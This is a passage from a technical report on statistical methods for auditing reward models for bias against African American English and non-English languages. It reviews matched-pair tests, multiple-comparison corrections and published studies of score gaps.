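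*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test on small samples, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. It advises against the exact test and the version with a "continuity correction" because both missed too many real differences. It recommends the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one medical study reanalysed in the paper, 16 patients had changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gave a p-value of 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with the mid-p test. Chandrahas's software uses the exact test when fewer than 25 items differ and the continuity correction otherwise, so an auditor who splits results into small categories should calculate the mid-p value separately.

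Sample size also limits what a negative result can show. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of δ when a share q of items changes outcome, an audit needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × q / δ².

When q is 0.14, detecting a four-point drop takes about 690 items, and detecting a two-point drop takes more than 2,700. Mire and colleagues had 1,843, too few to detect a two-point drop reliably. Four of the models they tested each lost about two points of accuracy. Only one of those drops was significant, but the other three models may well be less accurate on AAE too.

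A non-significant test is not enough to show that a model treats both dialects equally. One approach, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible. If that limit is one point, an interval from −0.5 to 0.8 supports a claim of equal treatment, but an interval from −1 to 5 does not.

### Testing many models

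Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models. If none had a real gap and the tests were independent, testing each model at the 5 percent level would give a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁷) of at least one false positive. They used Holm's correction, which keeps that chance at or below 5 percent across all 17 tests, even when the tests are related because all the models scored the same texts.

The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be at or below 0.05/m, the next at or below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. At the first failure, the auditor stops and declares all the remaining results non-significant. The following p-values are invented:

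| Model | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | Significant |
| B | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| C | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| D | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant |
| E | 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | Not significant, because D failed |

All five would have passed an uncorrected test. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which holds every p-value to 0.05/5, would have accepted only model A.

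The correction must cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas illustrates this with a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Ranking nine models takes 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correcting for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A dialect audit of five models on four tasks with two sets of texts would involve 40 tests. The auditor should decide before scoring which tests to correct together.

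### Several responses to one prompt

The calculations so far assume that items are independent. This assumption fails when an audit scores several responses to each prompt, or several rewrites of each response, because a prompt that produces a large gap for one response will often do so for the others.

Suppose the 1,000 invented pairs came from 200 prompts with five responses each, and gaps from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean would then be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times larger than the simple formula gives. The standard error would rise from 0.038 to 0.066, and the interval would widen to 0.11 to 0.37. The 1,000 pairs would provide about as much information as 333 independent pairs.

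Auditors can account for this correlation without estimating it by drawing 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all five responses each time a prompt comes up, and recalculating the mean gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results forms the confidence interval. The same procedure works for a difference in accuracy, where the ordinary McNemar test would also treat related items as independent.

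In Miller's tests with Anthropic's models, the adjustment multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading-comprehension benchmark and by 3.05 on another, which had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

### Gaps that cancel in the average

An average gap near zero may hide opposite gaps on different kinds of prompts. If SAE scores 0.8 points higher on 500 medical questions and AAE scores 0.8 points higher on 500 requests for casual conversation, the overall gap is zero. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around zero and make the model look even more neutral.

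Yang's results show a milder version of this. Averaged over ten models, the gap favoured SAE by 0.43 points on programming problems but favoured AAE by 0.14 on planning problems. The evidence is less certain than the tests imply. For programming, the t-value of 13.73 and effect size of about 0.25 correspond to some 3,000 observations, which is what ten models' scores on about 300 problems would give. If the models tend to show gaps on the same problems, those observations are not independent. Averaging raw scores also gives more weight to models whose scores span a wider range.

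An auditor could summarize the gaps better by standardizing them within each model, reporting them by task and resampling whole problems. The auditor should also test whether the gaps differ between tasks, since a significant gap in one task and a non-significant gap in another do not establish that the two gaps differ. The average absolute gap can reveal positive and negative gaps that cancel out within a task, but it is above zero for any rewording, so the auditor should compare it with the average absolute gap for the neutral SAE paraphrases.

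### Correlating scores with the amount of dialect

Paired tests treat a response with one dropped "is" the same as one with twenty dialect features. To capture this difference, Mire and colleagues also used the tweet-based classifier to give each text a continuous score, which they correlated with the reward. A negative correlation means that texts more like AAE receive lower rewards (one sentence in their paper mistakenly states the reverse).

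The paired test and the correlation can give opposite results. On the human-written texts, one model based on Mistral-7B scored the AAE versions slightly higher than their SAE counterparts, yet its rewards correlated at −0.17 with the classifier's AAE score. The paired test compares texts with the same content, while the correlation also compares texts about different things. If tweets with a high AAE score are more often about subjects the model scores low, the correlation will be negative even if the model doesn't penalize dialect. RewardBench adds a further problem because its responses answer different prompts, and the rewards for each prompt include their own arbitrary constant.

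The auditor can avoid both problems by correlating differences within pairs. For each pair of responses to one prompt, the auditor calculates how much the rewrite raised the classifier's AAE score and how much it lowered the reward. If the reward falls more when the AAE score rises more, that supports the dialect explanation. The analysis should also include the neutral paraphrases and misspelled controls, because heavier rewriting usually adds odd wording as well as dialect.

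## What matched rewrites show for African American English and other dialects

Two audits of open reward models used matched AAE and SAE texts and seemed to reach contradictory findings. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 models they tested scored SAE responses higher on average. Of the ten newer models Yang tested, some scored an answer higher when the user's question was in SAE, and others when it was in AAE. The audits rewrote different parts of the conversation, which explains some, but probably not all, of the disagreement.

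### Ranking responses written in AAE

Mire and colleagues chose 12 classifiers and five DPO models that did well on RewardBench at the time, ranging from roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy on 1,843 items before and after rewriting the prompt and both responses with the VALUE and PhonATe rules.

Every model was less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was significant for 12 models after Holm's correction. Classifiers and DPO models had similar drops. The table gives results for six of the models. In the last two columns, a positive effect size means the model scored SAE wording higher.

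| Model | Type | Accuracy in SAE | Change in AAE | Effect size, rule-made responses to AAE prompts | Effect size, human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | Classifier | 0.89 | −0.04 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Classifier | 0.82 | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2B | Classifier | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | DPO | 0.74 | −0.05 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
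| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | DPO | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

A four-point drop in accuracy is a larger proportional increase in errors for a model that makes few of them. InternLM2-20B, the most accurate model in SAE, ranked 11 percent of pairs wrongly in SAE and about 15 percent in AAE, an increase of roughly a third. It was still more accurate in AAE than all but one of the other models were in SAE, so a reward model's overall accuracy could matter more to AAE speakers than the size of its dialect gap.

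Some of the drop may come from stale labels. If a share f of the pairs have stale labels, a model with accuracy a appears to lose f(2a − 1). All the models scored the same texts, so f is the same for all of them. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat lost six points from an accuracy of 0.70, and stale labels would account for that whole loss if f were 0.15. At that rate InternLM2-20B would have lost almost 12 points, but it lost four. Stale labels cannot fully explain both results unless they were much more common among the pairs that one of the models had ranked correctly.

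FsfairX-LLaMA3 gives a rough upper estimate of f because its accuracy fell little, from 0.83 in SAE to two points lower in AAE. If the model was really no better in AAE than in SAE, f was at most about 3 percent. That would lower the average model's accuracy by just under two points, less than half the average drop. The estimate is loose because the published accuracies are rounded and each drop has a margin of error of one or two points.

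The failures that Mire and colleagues print suggest another cause. In four of the eight examples, the rejected response is only a number or one short sentence, so the rules had almost nothing to change. One prompt was "Divide 45 by 9". In SAE, a small InternLM2 model scored the right answer, 5, above the wrong answer, 22.5. Rewriting turned the right answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" and left "22.5" alone, and the ranking reversed. If each edit costs a response k points, and the chosen and rejected responses contain e⁺ and e⁻ edits, the lead of the chosen response shrinks by

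k(e⁺ − e⁻).

If each edit lowers the score by 0.1 points (k = 0.1), a long answer with 20 edits would lose 1.9 points of its lead over a refusal with one edit. The model could then wrongly prefer the refusal, even if it understood both texts, because the rewriting lowered the longer text's score more.

Unequal editing is unlikely to be the main cause, though. If it were, the models with the strongest preference for SAE wording should have lost the most accuracy. But RM-Mistral-7B had the second-strongest preference after AAE prompts and lost two points, while BTRM-Qwen2-7B had the second-weakest and lost seven. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar numbers of edits would show whether unequal editing is the main cause.

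Some mistakes favored unsafe answers, and others favored needless refusals. With AAE texts, one model scored instructions for killing someone above a refusal. Another scored a refusal above a helpful answer when the user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room. Average accuracy combines these two kinds of error, so an audit of safety data should count them separately.

### The preference for SAE wording

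Mire and colleagues also compared SAE and AAE versions of a response to the same prompt. When the prompt was in AAE, every model scored the SAE response higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. If these are d_z values and the score differences are roughly normal, the SAE response scored higher in about 63 percent of pairs for the model with the smallest effect and 80 percent for the model with the largest. Because both responses answer the same prompt, training on these scores would reward a policy for answering AAE speakers in SAE.

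The effect sizes after SAE prompts were similar, ranging from 0.39 to 0.96 and averaging 0.62, compared with 0.57 after AAE prompts. These figures suggest that the models score SAE wording higher by a margin that mostly doesn't depend on the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues describe a stark difference in how the models mirror the two dialects, but nearly the same margin looks like mirroring when the user writes in SAE and like steering when the user writes in AAE.

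Adaptation was small and depended on the type of model. All 12 classifiers preferred SAE slightly less after an AAE prompt, but only one of the five DPO models did. Of the other four, two showed no change to two decimal places and two preferred SAE slightly more. Five models are too few for a general claim about DPO. Also, comparing effect sizes with different denominators only approximates the adaptation measure M.

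The largest effects in the paper, from 0.44 to 1.03, come from an experiment whose design is less clear. Mire and colleagues say that they compared SAE and AAE responses but do not give the dialect of the prompts. If all the prompts had been in SAE, the effects should have matched those for SAE prompts. They were larger for 15 models and equal for two, so the prompts probably changed dialect along with the responses. The comparison would then be the diagonal of the two-by-two design, which splits into two parts:

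r(x_SAE, y_SAE) − r(x_AAE, y_AAE)
= [ r(x_SAE, y_SAE) − r(x_SAE, y_AAE) ] + [ r(x_SAE, y_AAE) − r(x_AAE, y_AAE) ].

The first bracket changes only the response, and the second changes only the question. The average effect was 0.68 for the whole difference and 0.62 for changing the response alone. Effect sizes do not add exactly, but the question's dialect seems to have contributed little.

### Texts that people wrote

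The consistent preference for SAE disappeared on the 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, which Mire and colleagues scored as responses to an empty prompt. Six models significantly favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant preference. Effect sizes ran from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE.

The three strongest preferences for AAE came from DPO models. These results deserve less weight because a tweet with no prompt is very unlike anything DPO training was meant to affect. The 12 classifiers split evenly, with five on each side and two in between.

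Mire and colleagues found some support for a penalty on AAE when they correlated rewards with the tweet-based classifier's AAE score. Nine models gave lower rewards to human-written texts that were more like AAE, though this is weaker evidence than the paired scores.

### One answer to a question in two dialects

Yang used the 1,200 problems from the rebuilt ReDial benchmark and changed the question but not the answer. The ten reward models came from three developers, Ai2, QRM and Skywork, and had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

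Five models scored the answer significantly higher after the SAE question, three scored it significantly higher after the AAE question, and two showed no significant gap. Yang did not correct for testing ten models. With Holm's correction, the weakest result favouring SAE would no longer be significant, leaving four results favouring SAE and three favouring AAE.

Yang describes the effects as small because, with all the models pooled, no task had an effect size above about 0.25. But pooling models with opposite preferences makes the average smaller. Dividing each model's t-value by √1200 gives its d_z. The largest values are 0.42 in favour of SAE, for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and 0.31 in favour of AAE, for an Ai2 model of the same size.

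The direction of the gap also varied by task, favouring SAE on programming problems and AAE on logic and planning problems. There was no significant gap on mathematics. Yang concludes that every model's preference changes with the topic. The paper's tables do not establish this, because they break the gaps down by model or by task but not by both. A few models with large gaps on programming problems could produce the pattern seen when all models are pooled.

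Yang calls the bias incoherent, but these gaps are between scores on different prompts. The training loss does not control such gaps, so one would expect their signs to be unstable.

Yang also scored isolated words and word pieces as answers to a single prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts. When Yang combined the dialects, all ten models scored the dialect-only tokens higher on average. However, the tokens are not matched pairs. The SAE list includes "Calculate" and "regardless", and the dialect list includes "wanna" and "lil", so the gap may partly reflect how well the words answer the question rather than their dialect.

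The test supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can score AAE questions lower without penalizing each dialect word individually. Removing those words might therefore leave the gap in place.

### How much the design explains

The main comparisons differ in more than their results:

| Comparison | What changes dialect | Kind of gap | Models favouring SAE | Models favouring AAE | No significant preference |
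|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, RewardBench, AAE prompts | Response | Same-prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, RewardBench, SAE prompts | Response | Same-prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written texts | Response to an empty prompt | Same-prompt | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Yang, ReDial | Question | Cross-prompt | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Much of the difference between the two audits comes from which part of the conversation each one rewrote. In Mire and colleagues' data, rewriting the response had a large effect, and rewriting the question seems to have added little. Yang's smaller and less consistent gaps fit that result, so the two audits don't contradict each other.

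This cannot be the whole explanation, because the human-written comparison also changed the response and gave mixed results. Something else about the rewritten RewardBench texts must matter too, possibly the spelling. PhonATe respelled words by rule, while human translators wrote ReDial's AAE questions, according to *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026). Mire and colleagues did not publish scores for texts with only the grammatical edits, so the paper does not show how much of the gap comes from the spellings.

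Oh and colleagues give another reason to distrust rule-based texts. They worked with native speakers of several national varieties of English and found that rules taken directly from eWAVE, the atlas behind Multi-VALUE, produced exaggerated and sometimes outdated dialect. For example, Irish annotators flagged "thou" as archaic. VALUE uses its own rules for AAE, but whole responses with many of its edits could have the same problem.

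The subject matter also differs. RewardBench responses are mostly formal chatbot prose, where a dropped "is" stands out more than it would in a tweet. A reward model might score the AAE version lower because its style is inconsistent. Rewriting a tweet in SAE, by contrast, can make it sound stiff. If style explains the scores, the same model could score SAE higher in an explanation of identity theft and AAE higher in a joke, without favoring either dialect overall.

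An auditor could separate these explanations using existing texts, by applying the VALUE and PhonATe rules to the SAE half of the human-written corpus. This would give three versions of every text: human AAE, human SAE and rule-made AAE. If the rule-made AAE scored well below the human AAE, the rules would be responsible for at least part of the gap. If the two scored about the same, the subject matter or the missing prompts would be the more likely explanation.

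The effect of model age is harder to assess because the audits have no reward model in common. Mire and colleagues tested models built on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and early Qwen models, while Yang's were built on Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Newer models may well penalize AAE less, but the older models had already given mixed results on human-written texts. Scoring Yang's ten models on Mire and colleagues' texts would answer the question with little compute, since reproducing the original study took fewer than 50 GPU hours.

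### Why models trained on similar data differ

Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy drop comes partly from a lack of AAE in preference data. They ran the tweet-based classifier on the public training data of 13 models. The average AAE share for each model was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in AAE. These results fit their explanation but cannot test it, because none of the models had been trained on much AAE. Training the same model with and without AAE preference pairs would test it.

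Preference data cannot be the only influence on these disparities. RM-Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on the same preference dataset, yet their effect sizes after AAE prompts were 0.75 and 0.34, and on the human-written texts their effects had opposite signs. Yang's results show a similar contrast between two Ai2 reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B. The one trained from the base model scored answers to SAE questions 0.41 points higher on average, while the one trained from the instruction-tuned model scored answers to AAE questions 0.19 points higher.

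These differences are consistent with *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which examined ten open reward models. Llama-based models favoured words associated with "agency", while Gemma-based models favoured words associated with "communion". The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical. The study did not test dialect, but it shows that a reward model's preferences can come from the language model it was built from.

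Yang's experiments on language models suggest how this could happen with dialect. The last layer of a reward model typically computes

r = w · h + b,

where h is the list of numbers by which the network represents the text, and w and b are learned weights. The score gap between two versions of a text is then w · (h_SAE − h_AAE). Yang trained a simple linear classifier on such lists from nine language models, and it told AAE questions from SAE questions with at least 99 percent accuracy. Dialect is therefore easy for a final layer to pick up. Whether a reward model penalizes it depends on w, and with little AAE in the preference data, training gives w few reasons to ignore it.

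### Other dialects

There is much less evidence about how trained reward models score other dialects. Yang's test of isolated tokens covered Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Dialect tokens again scored higher on average, with standardized gaps of 0.39 for Chicano English and 0.40 for Singaporean English, but only 0.13 for Appalachian English and 0.03 for Indian English. The tokens came from texts that Multi-VALUE generated using rules, so its errors affect this comparison, as does the mismatch in meaning.

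The Indian English result also shows how one model can distort an average. SAE tokens averaged 0.11 points higher in raw scores. Almost all of that gap came from a Gemma-based Skywork model with a wide range of scores, which scored SAE tokens 2.15 points higher. After Yang standardized the scores within each model, Indian English tokens were very slightly ahead, so an audit that published only the raw average would have reported the opposite preference.

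Other studies have measured systems that answer questions, so their results do not carry over directly to reward models. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues found that rewriting multiple-choice questions in non-standard dialects lowered language models' accuracy by up to 20 percent. Some grammatical features lowered accuracy much more than others. A reward-model audit could likewise apply one feature at a time and measure how much the score changes. Mire and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Michael Ryan and others, in which preference training had unequal effects on several global varieties of English. That study concerns models after training, when the reward model is only one possible source of the difference.

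Developers who use a prompted language model as a judge need to audit it separately from a trained reward model, because one can be biased when the other is not. The judge follows instructions and gives its choice in words, while the reward model outputs a number. Oh and colleagues advise against using language models to judge whether a reply suits a dialect, because their knowledge of dialects is too limited. They gave 17 models a conversation and several possible replies, each in a different variety of English, and asked for the reply that matched the user's variety. Even the strongest models chose correctly only about 70 percent of the time.

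Identifying the user's variety was just as difficult. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized Canadian English in 33 percent of conversations and labelled 31 percent as American. Qwen3-235B recognized it in 15 percent and labelled 69 percent as American. These models date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. If a judge mistakes Canadian spelling for an error or a different dialect, its preference labels could pass that mistake on to a reward model.

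The two-by-two design would also work for dialects of other languages, such as Egyptian and Standard Arabic. The existing rewriting rules and tweet-based classifier depend on descriptions and samples of American English, so an auditor would have to rebuild them or, better, collect texts from speakers.

### Whether a model should reply in the user's dialect

One objection to calling the preference for SAE a bias is that many AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to answer in AAE. The main evidence is from *Finding A Voice*, in which Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) built a text chatbot that answered in AAE, and AAE speakers gave it low ratings. They had it write each response first and put it into AAE in a separate step, so that stereotypes linked to the dialect would not change the content.

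Those speakers were judging a machine's attempt at AAE, so the low ratings may partly reflect how it sounded. Oh and colleagues' work suggests that the amount of dialect also matters. They wrote two kinds of reply in each of six varieties of English (Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish). One kind used the grammatical features that people use in their own speech or writing. The other, more restrained kind kept local vocabulary and spelling but used only the grammatical features that native linguists considered suitable for a chatbot. On average, native speakers preferred the restrained reply in 80.65 percent of pairs and the other in 4.23 percent. The share preferring the restrained reply ranged from 99 percent in Irish English to 53 percent in Indian English, where speakers often had no preference.

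The study shows that closely imitating a user's grammar is a poor way to adapt to them. It does not show that these speakers wanted a standard American answer, because neither kind of reply was in SAE. Mire and colleagues compared SAE with heavily edited AAE, so they did not test the restrained kind of reply that speakers of the other varieties preferred. It is unclear whether AAE speakers would prefer it too. The other study treated dialects as national varieties, and countries such as Australia have their own standard spelling and vocabulary, which a chatbot can use without imitating casual speech. AAE mostly shares its standard spelling with SAE, so a restrained reply in AAE might look much like one in SAE.

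There are also objections on principle to chatbots that use AAE. Mire and colleagues warn of cultural appropriation and of companies using the dialect without involving its speakers. They propose letting AAE speakers decide, and they expect individual preferences to differ. An average rating therefore cannot settle the question for everyone, and a reward model that scores AAE lower whatever the user writes cannot serve users who want it.

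If most AAE speakers do prefer replies in SAE, that would justify some same-prompt gap, but only of a particular size. If a share p of them prefer the SAE wording, the gap that matches their preference is

ln( p / (1 − p) ).

For p = 0.6, the gap is about 0.41 points. A gap of 1.5 points would imply that 82 percent prefer SAE, which considerably overstates a 60 percent preference. Mire and colleagues reported standardized effects rather than gaps in points, so their results cannot be compared with these figures.

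The objection does not apply when a user asks for AAE, for example in dialogue for a short story or in help with a message to a friend. It also does not justify scoring an answer lower because the question was in AAE, since someone can want an answer in SAE and still expect the system to understand a question in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which AAE speakers described the frustration and extra work of switching to SAE so that a system would serve them better.

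The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Mire and colleagues found a four-point drop when they rewrote both responses in AAE, but a reward model would rarely have to compare two AAE responses if chatbots answer in SAE. For most AAE speakers, the more relevant test would pair an AAE prompt with the original SAE responses and check whether the reward model still scores the better one higher. Mire and colleagues did not report this test, although they already had all the texts it needs. The test would avoid artificial AAE responses, and the original preference labels would be more likely to hold because the responses would be unchanged.

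## What translated pairs show across languages

Translating a text replaces nearly all of its words, unlike rewriting it in AAE, which keeps most of them. Translated pairs are easier to produce in bulk, so auditors have compared reward models across more languages than dialects. As with AAE, they found lower accuracy outside English, although the scores were often higher than for English text.

### Accuracy outside English

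Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, made the first broad measurement. They translated RewardBench's prompts and responses into 23 languages with Google Translate. People checked the translations, and the researchers removed items that had several errors or relied on concepts specific to English, leaving about 2,870 items per language.

The researchers tested about two dozen models, including classifiers, DPO models and generative reward models, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy was about 3 percent lower than in English for the generative models and more than 8 percent lower for each of the other two types. The drop was more than 13 percent for the worst classifiers and DPO models.

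The averages hide large differences between languages. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a classifier, was right on 79.8 percent of items in Spanish but only 64.0 percent in Hebrew. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, stayed between 81.9 and 85.2 percent in every language.

Part of the drop may come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues switched to NLLB, a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 3 percent. Translation may also have changed which response people prefer, making some of the original labels wrong. Native speakers agreed with the original preference on 98.0 percent of sampled items in Spanish, 95.3 percent in Indonesian and 94.2 percent in Hindi. If every disagreement reflected such a change, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent would appear to lose 1.2 points in Spanish and 3.5 in Hindi. The real loss is probably smaller, because the researchers attribute most of the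 disagreements to annotators' mistakes. They published this check for only these three languages, so it doesn't cover Hebrew, where URM did worst.

Equal accuracy in two languages would not guarantee the same rankings, since a model can make mistakes on different items in each language. Gureja and colleagues also measured how often each model picked the same response in English and in translation, adjusting for chance agreement. No model was fully consistent. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B but less accurate.

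Translated items also keep the subject matter of the English originals. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chatbot. A reward model's accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well the chatbots handled questions about particular cultures. Accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark, which uses culture-specific questions, explained more than 60 percent. Good results on translated pairs are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will serve speakers of a language well on local subjects.

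### Higher scores in less common languages

Accuracy does not measure whether a model gives higher scores in one language than in another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared the scores directly, using 400 items from RewardBench and M-RewardBench in English and 22 other languages. They tested four classifier reward models, which received only the prompt and response, and four prompted judges, which also received instructions to rate the response from 1 to 5. The researchers translated these instructions into each item's language, so a judge's ratings could differ between languages because of the instructions as well as the conversation.

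All eight models gave significantly different scores to different languages. The table shows nine of the languages, with reward scores standardized within each model and then averaged. The last column gives the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on safety items.

| Language | Average reward score | Average judge rating | Skywork accuracy, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.54 | 3.51 | 84% |
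| Hebrew | 0.29 | 3.44 | 85% |
| Arabic | 0.22 | 3.39 | 79% |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 3.71 | 85% |
| Ukrainian | 0.21 | 3.37 | 87% |
| French | −0.30 | 3.23 | 90% |
| Chinese | −0.38 | 3.33 | 85% |
| Indonesian | −0.38 | 3.30 | 92% |
| English | −0.54 | 3.25 | 93% |

Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored high with both the reward models and the judge models. Among the reward models, Greek had the highest average and English the lowest. The judges rated Hindi highest and Italian lowest, half a point apart. The effect of language depended heavily on the model and the task. Language alone explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the Skywork Llama model's scores on Chat-Hard, a set of deliberately tricky chat items, but only 0.7 percent in a Qwen-based model's scores on reasoning items.

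Zhou and colleagues compared the averages with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For reward models, the rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less web text tended to score higher. Indonesian was a clear exception, because its average was close to English's even though the paper classes it as having fewer resources than Hindi or Arabic.

The correlation may not extend to languages with very little text online. The study includes no language that it classifies as low-resource, and it classifies Hindi and Arabic as "high", so it doesn't show how reward models would score Yoruba or Quechua. The ranking of languages also varies more between reward models than the averages suggest. The two Llama-based reward models had a correlation of 0.59 between their language averages, and some pairs of reward models built on different language models had correlations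 near zero. An auditor therefore has to measure each reward model's language gaps separately.

The English text also differs from the others because it is the original. Zhou and colleagues describe the other versions as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate with human checks. Machine translation might raise a score by smoothing a clumsy answer. To test this, an auditor could translate the English responses into another language and back, then score the result. This would not easily explain why Greek scored so much higher than French, since both are translations.

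Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on Safety and Chat-Hard items. Languages with less web text again received higher ratings, with rank correlations between amount of web text and rating of −0.58 to −0.73. On safety items, the highest and lowest language averages were 0.63 points apart for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. Stronger models have since replaced both of these 2025 models, so the pattern may not hold for the best current judges.

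### One cut-off, different acceptance rates

Adding the same bonus to the score of every response in a language has the same effect as raising the scores' free constant. Accuracy stays the same, but more responses pass a fixed cut-off.

Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score for each model and category and applied it to all languages. On safety items, the Skywork Llama model ranked 93 percent of pairs correctly in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. The filter accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. If scores in both languages follow bell curves of equal width, those rates imply that the average Ukrainian score is about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the English average.

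The responses in this analysis were all ones that people had rejected, so a higher acceptance rate means that more bad answers pass. This makes the Ukrainian figure worse than it first appears. Not all the rejected responses were harmful, since on some borderline safety questions the rejected answer is a needless refusal.

In one example, the prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the rejected response accepts the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, and the paper reports that the filter blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one. This is hard to reconcile with the medians given elsewhere in the paper for the same model and category, which are −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Those medians suggest a cut-off low enough for both versions to pass. The scores still differ by about eight points, but whether the filter treats the two versions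 differently depends on the cut-off.

The average gap between the most and least accepted languages was 43.0 points on Chat-Hard, 36.9 on Safety, 33.8 on Chat and 20.1 on Reasoning. The paper gives 43 points as the maximum, but this appears to be an average over the four reward models, which would explain why Skywork's gap between English and Ukrainian is 44.

Some of each gap is due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. With 100 responses per language, an acceptance rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points. Even if all languages had the same true rate, the highest and lowest of 23 independent rates would typically be about 19 points apart. The gap expected by chance is smaller here because every language uses the same items, but the Reasoning result is still much less secure than the Chat-Hard result.

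Accuracy was less uniform than the paper suggests. On chat items, URM was right 97 percent of the time in English but only 56 percent in Hebrew, a gap that an ordinary accuracy audit would have caught. The results with accuracy above 95 percent are better evidence of a problem that such an audit would miss, because acceptance rates there still differed by up to 34 points.

The problem occurs in existing moderation tools as well as in benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gianluca Nogara and others, which found that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, would moderate roughly four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The obvious response is to set a separate cut-off for each language, but this requires language-identification software, which makes mistakes on text that mixes languages.

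### How accuracy can fall while scores rise

It may seem odd that a model would score a language higher while ranking its answers less accurately. But accuracy depends on the distance between the good and bad answers, while the average depends on where both of them lie. In an invented example, good answers in English average 4 points and bad ones −6. After translation into Greek, the good answers average 2 and the bad ones −1:

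| | Good answers | Bad answers | Lead of good answers | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 4 | −6 | 10 | −1 |
| **Greek** | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The overall average is higher in Greek, but the good answer's lead over the bad one is much smaller. Because individual answers vary around these averages, the model would rank more Greek pairs incorrectly. A cut-off at −3 would also accept the typical bad answer in Greek but block it in English.

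The example suggests another explanation for Zhou and colleagues' results. They report language averages only for rejected responses, which they chose because the scores varied more. If a model handles Greek less well than English, it may fail to detect the flaws in a bad answer and score it closer to a good one. This would raise the Greek average for rejected responses even if the model gave Greek no general bonus.

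Other figures in the paper fit this explanation. On safety items, the Skywork Llama model tended to be less accurate in the languages where its scores were higher, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the 23 languages. Scores across all the reward models varied most in English (standard deviation 5.92) and least in Persian (4.69). A weaker distinction between good and bad answers would narrow the spread in this way, while a constant bonus would not change it.

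To separate the two explanations, an auditor should also score the preferred responses. If scores for the preferred and rejected responses rise by about the same amount, the model generally prefers text in that language. If scores for the rejected responses rise while those for the preferred responses stay the same or fall, the model is worse at telling the two apart.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

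Zhou and colleagues propose a different reason for the higher scores. In a language that a model knows less well, they suggest, it has a less definite standard for good writing and gives more generous scores. They measured the model's uncertainty by how surprising a response was to the language model underlying the reward model:

NLL = −Σ log P( token j | prompt and earlier tokens ).

This sum, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is large when the language model assigns low probabilities to the words that appear. When the researchers averaged over all four reward models, languages with a higher NLL tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was less consistent across the 16 combinations of model and task, ranging from −0.66 to 0.86 with an average of 0.38.

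They then tested whether language still mattered among responses with similar NLL, using the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ × NLL + (a separate constant for each language) + error.

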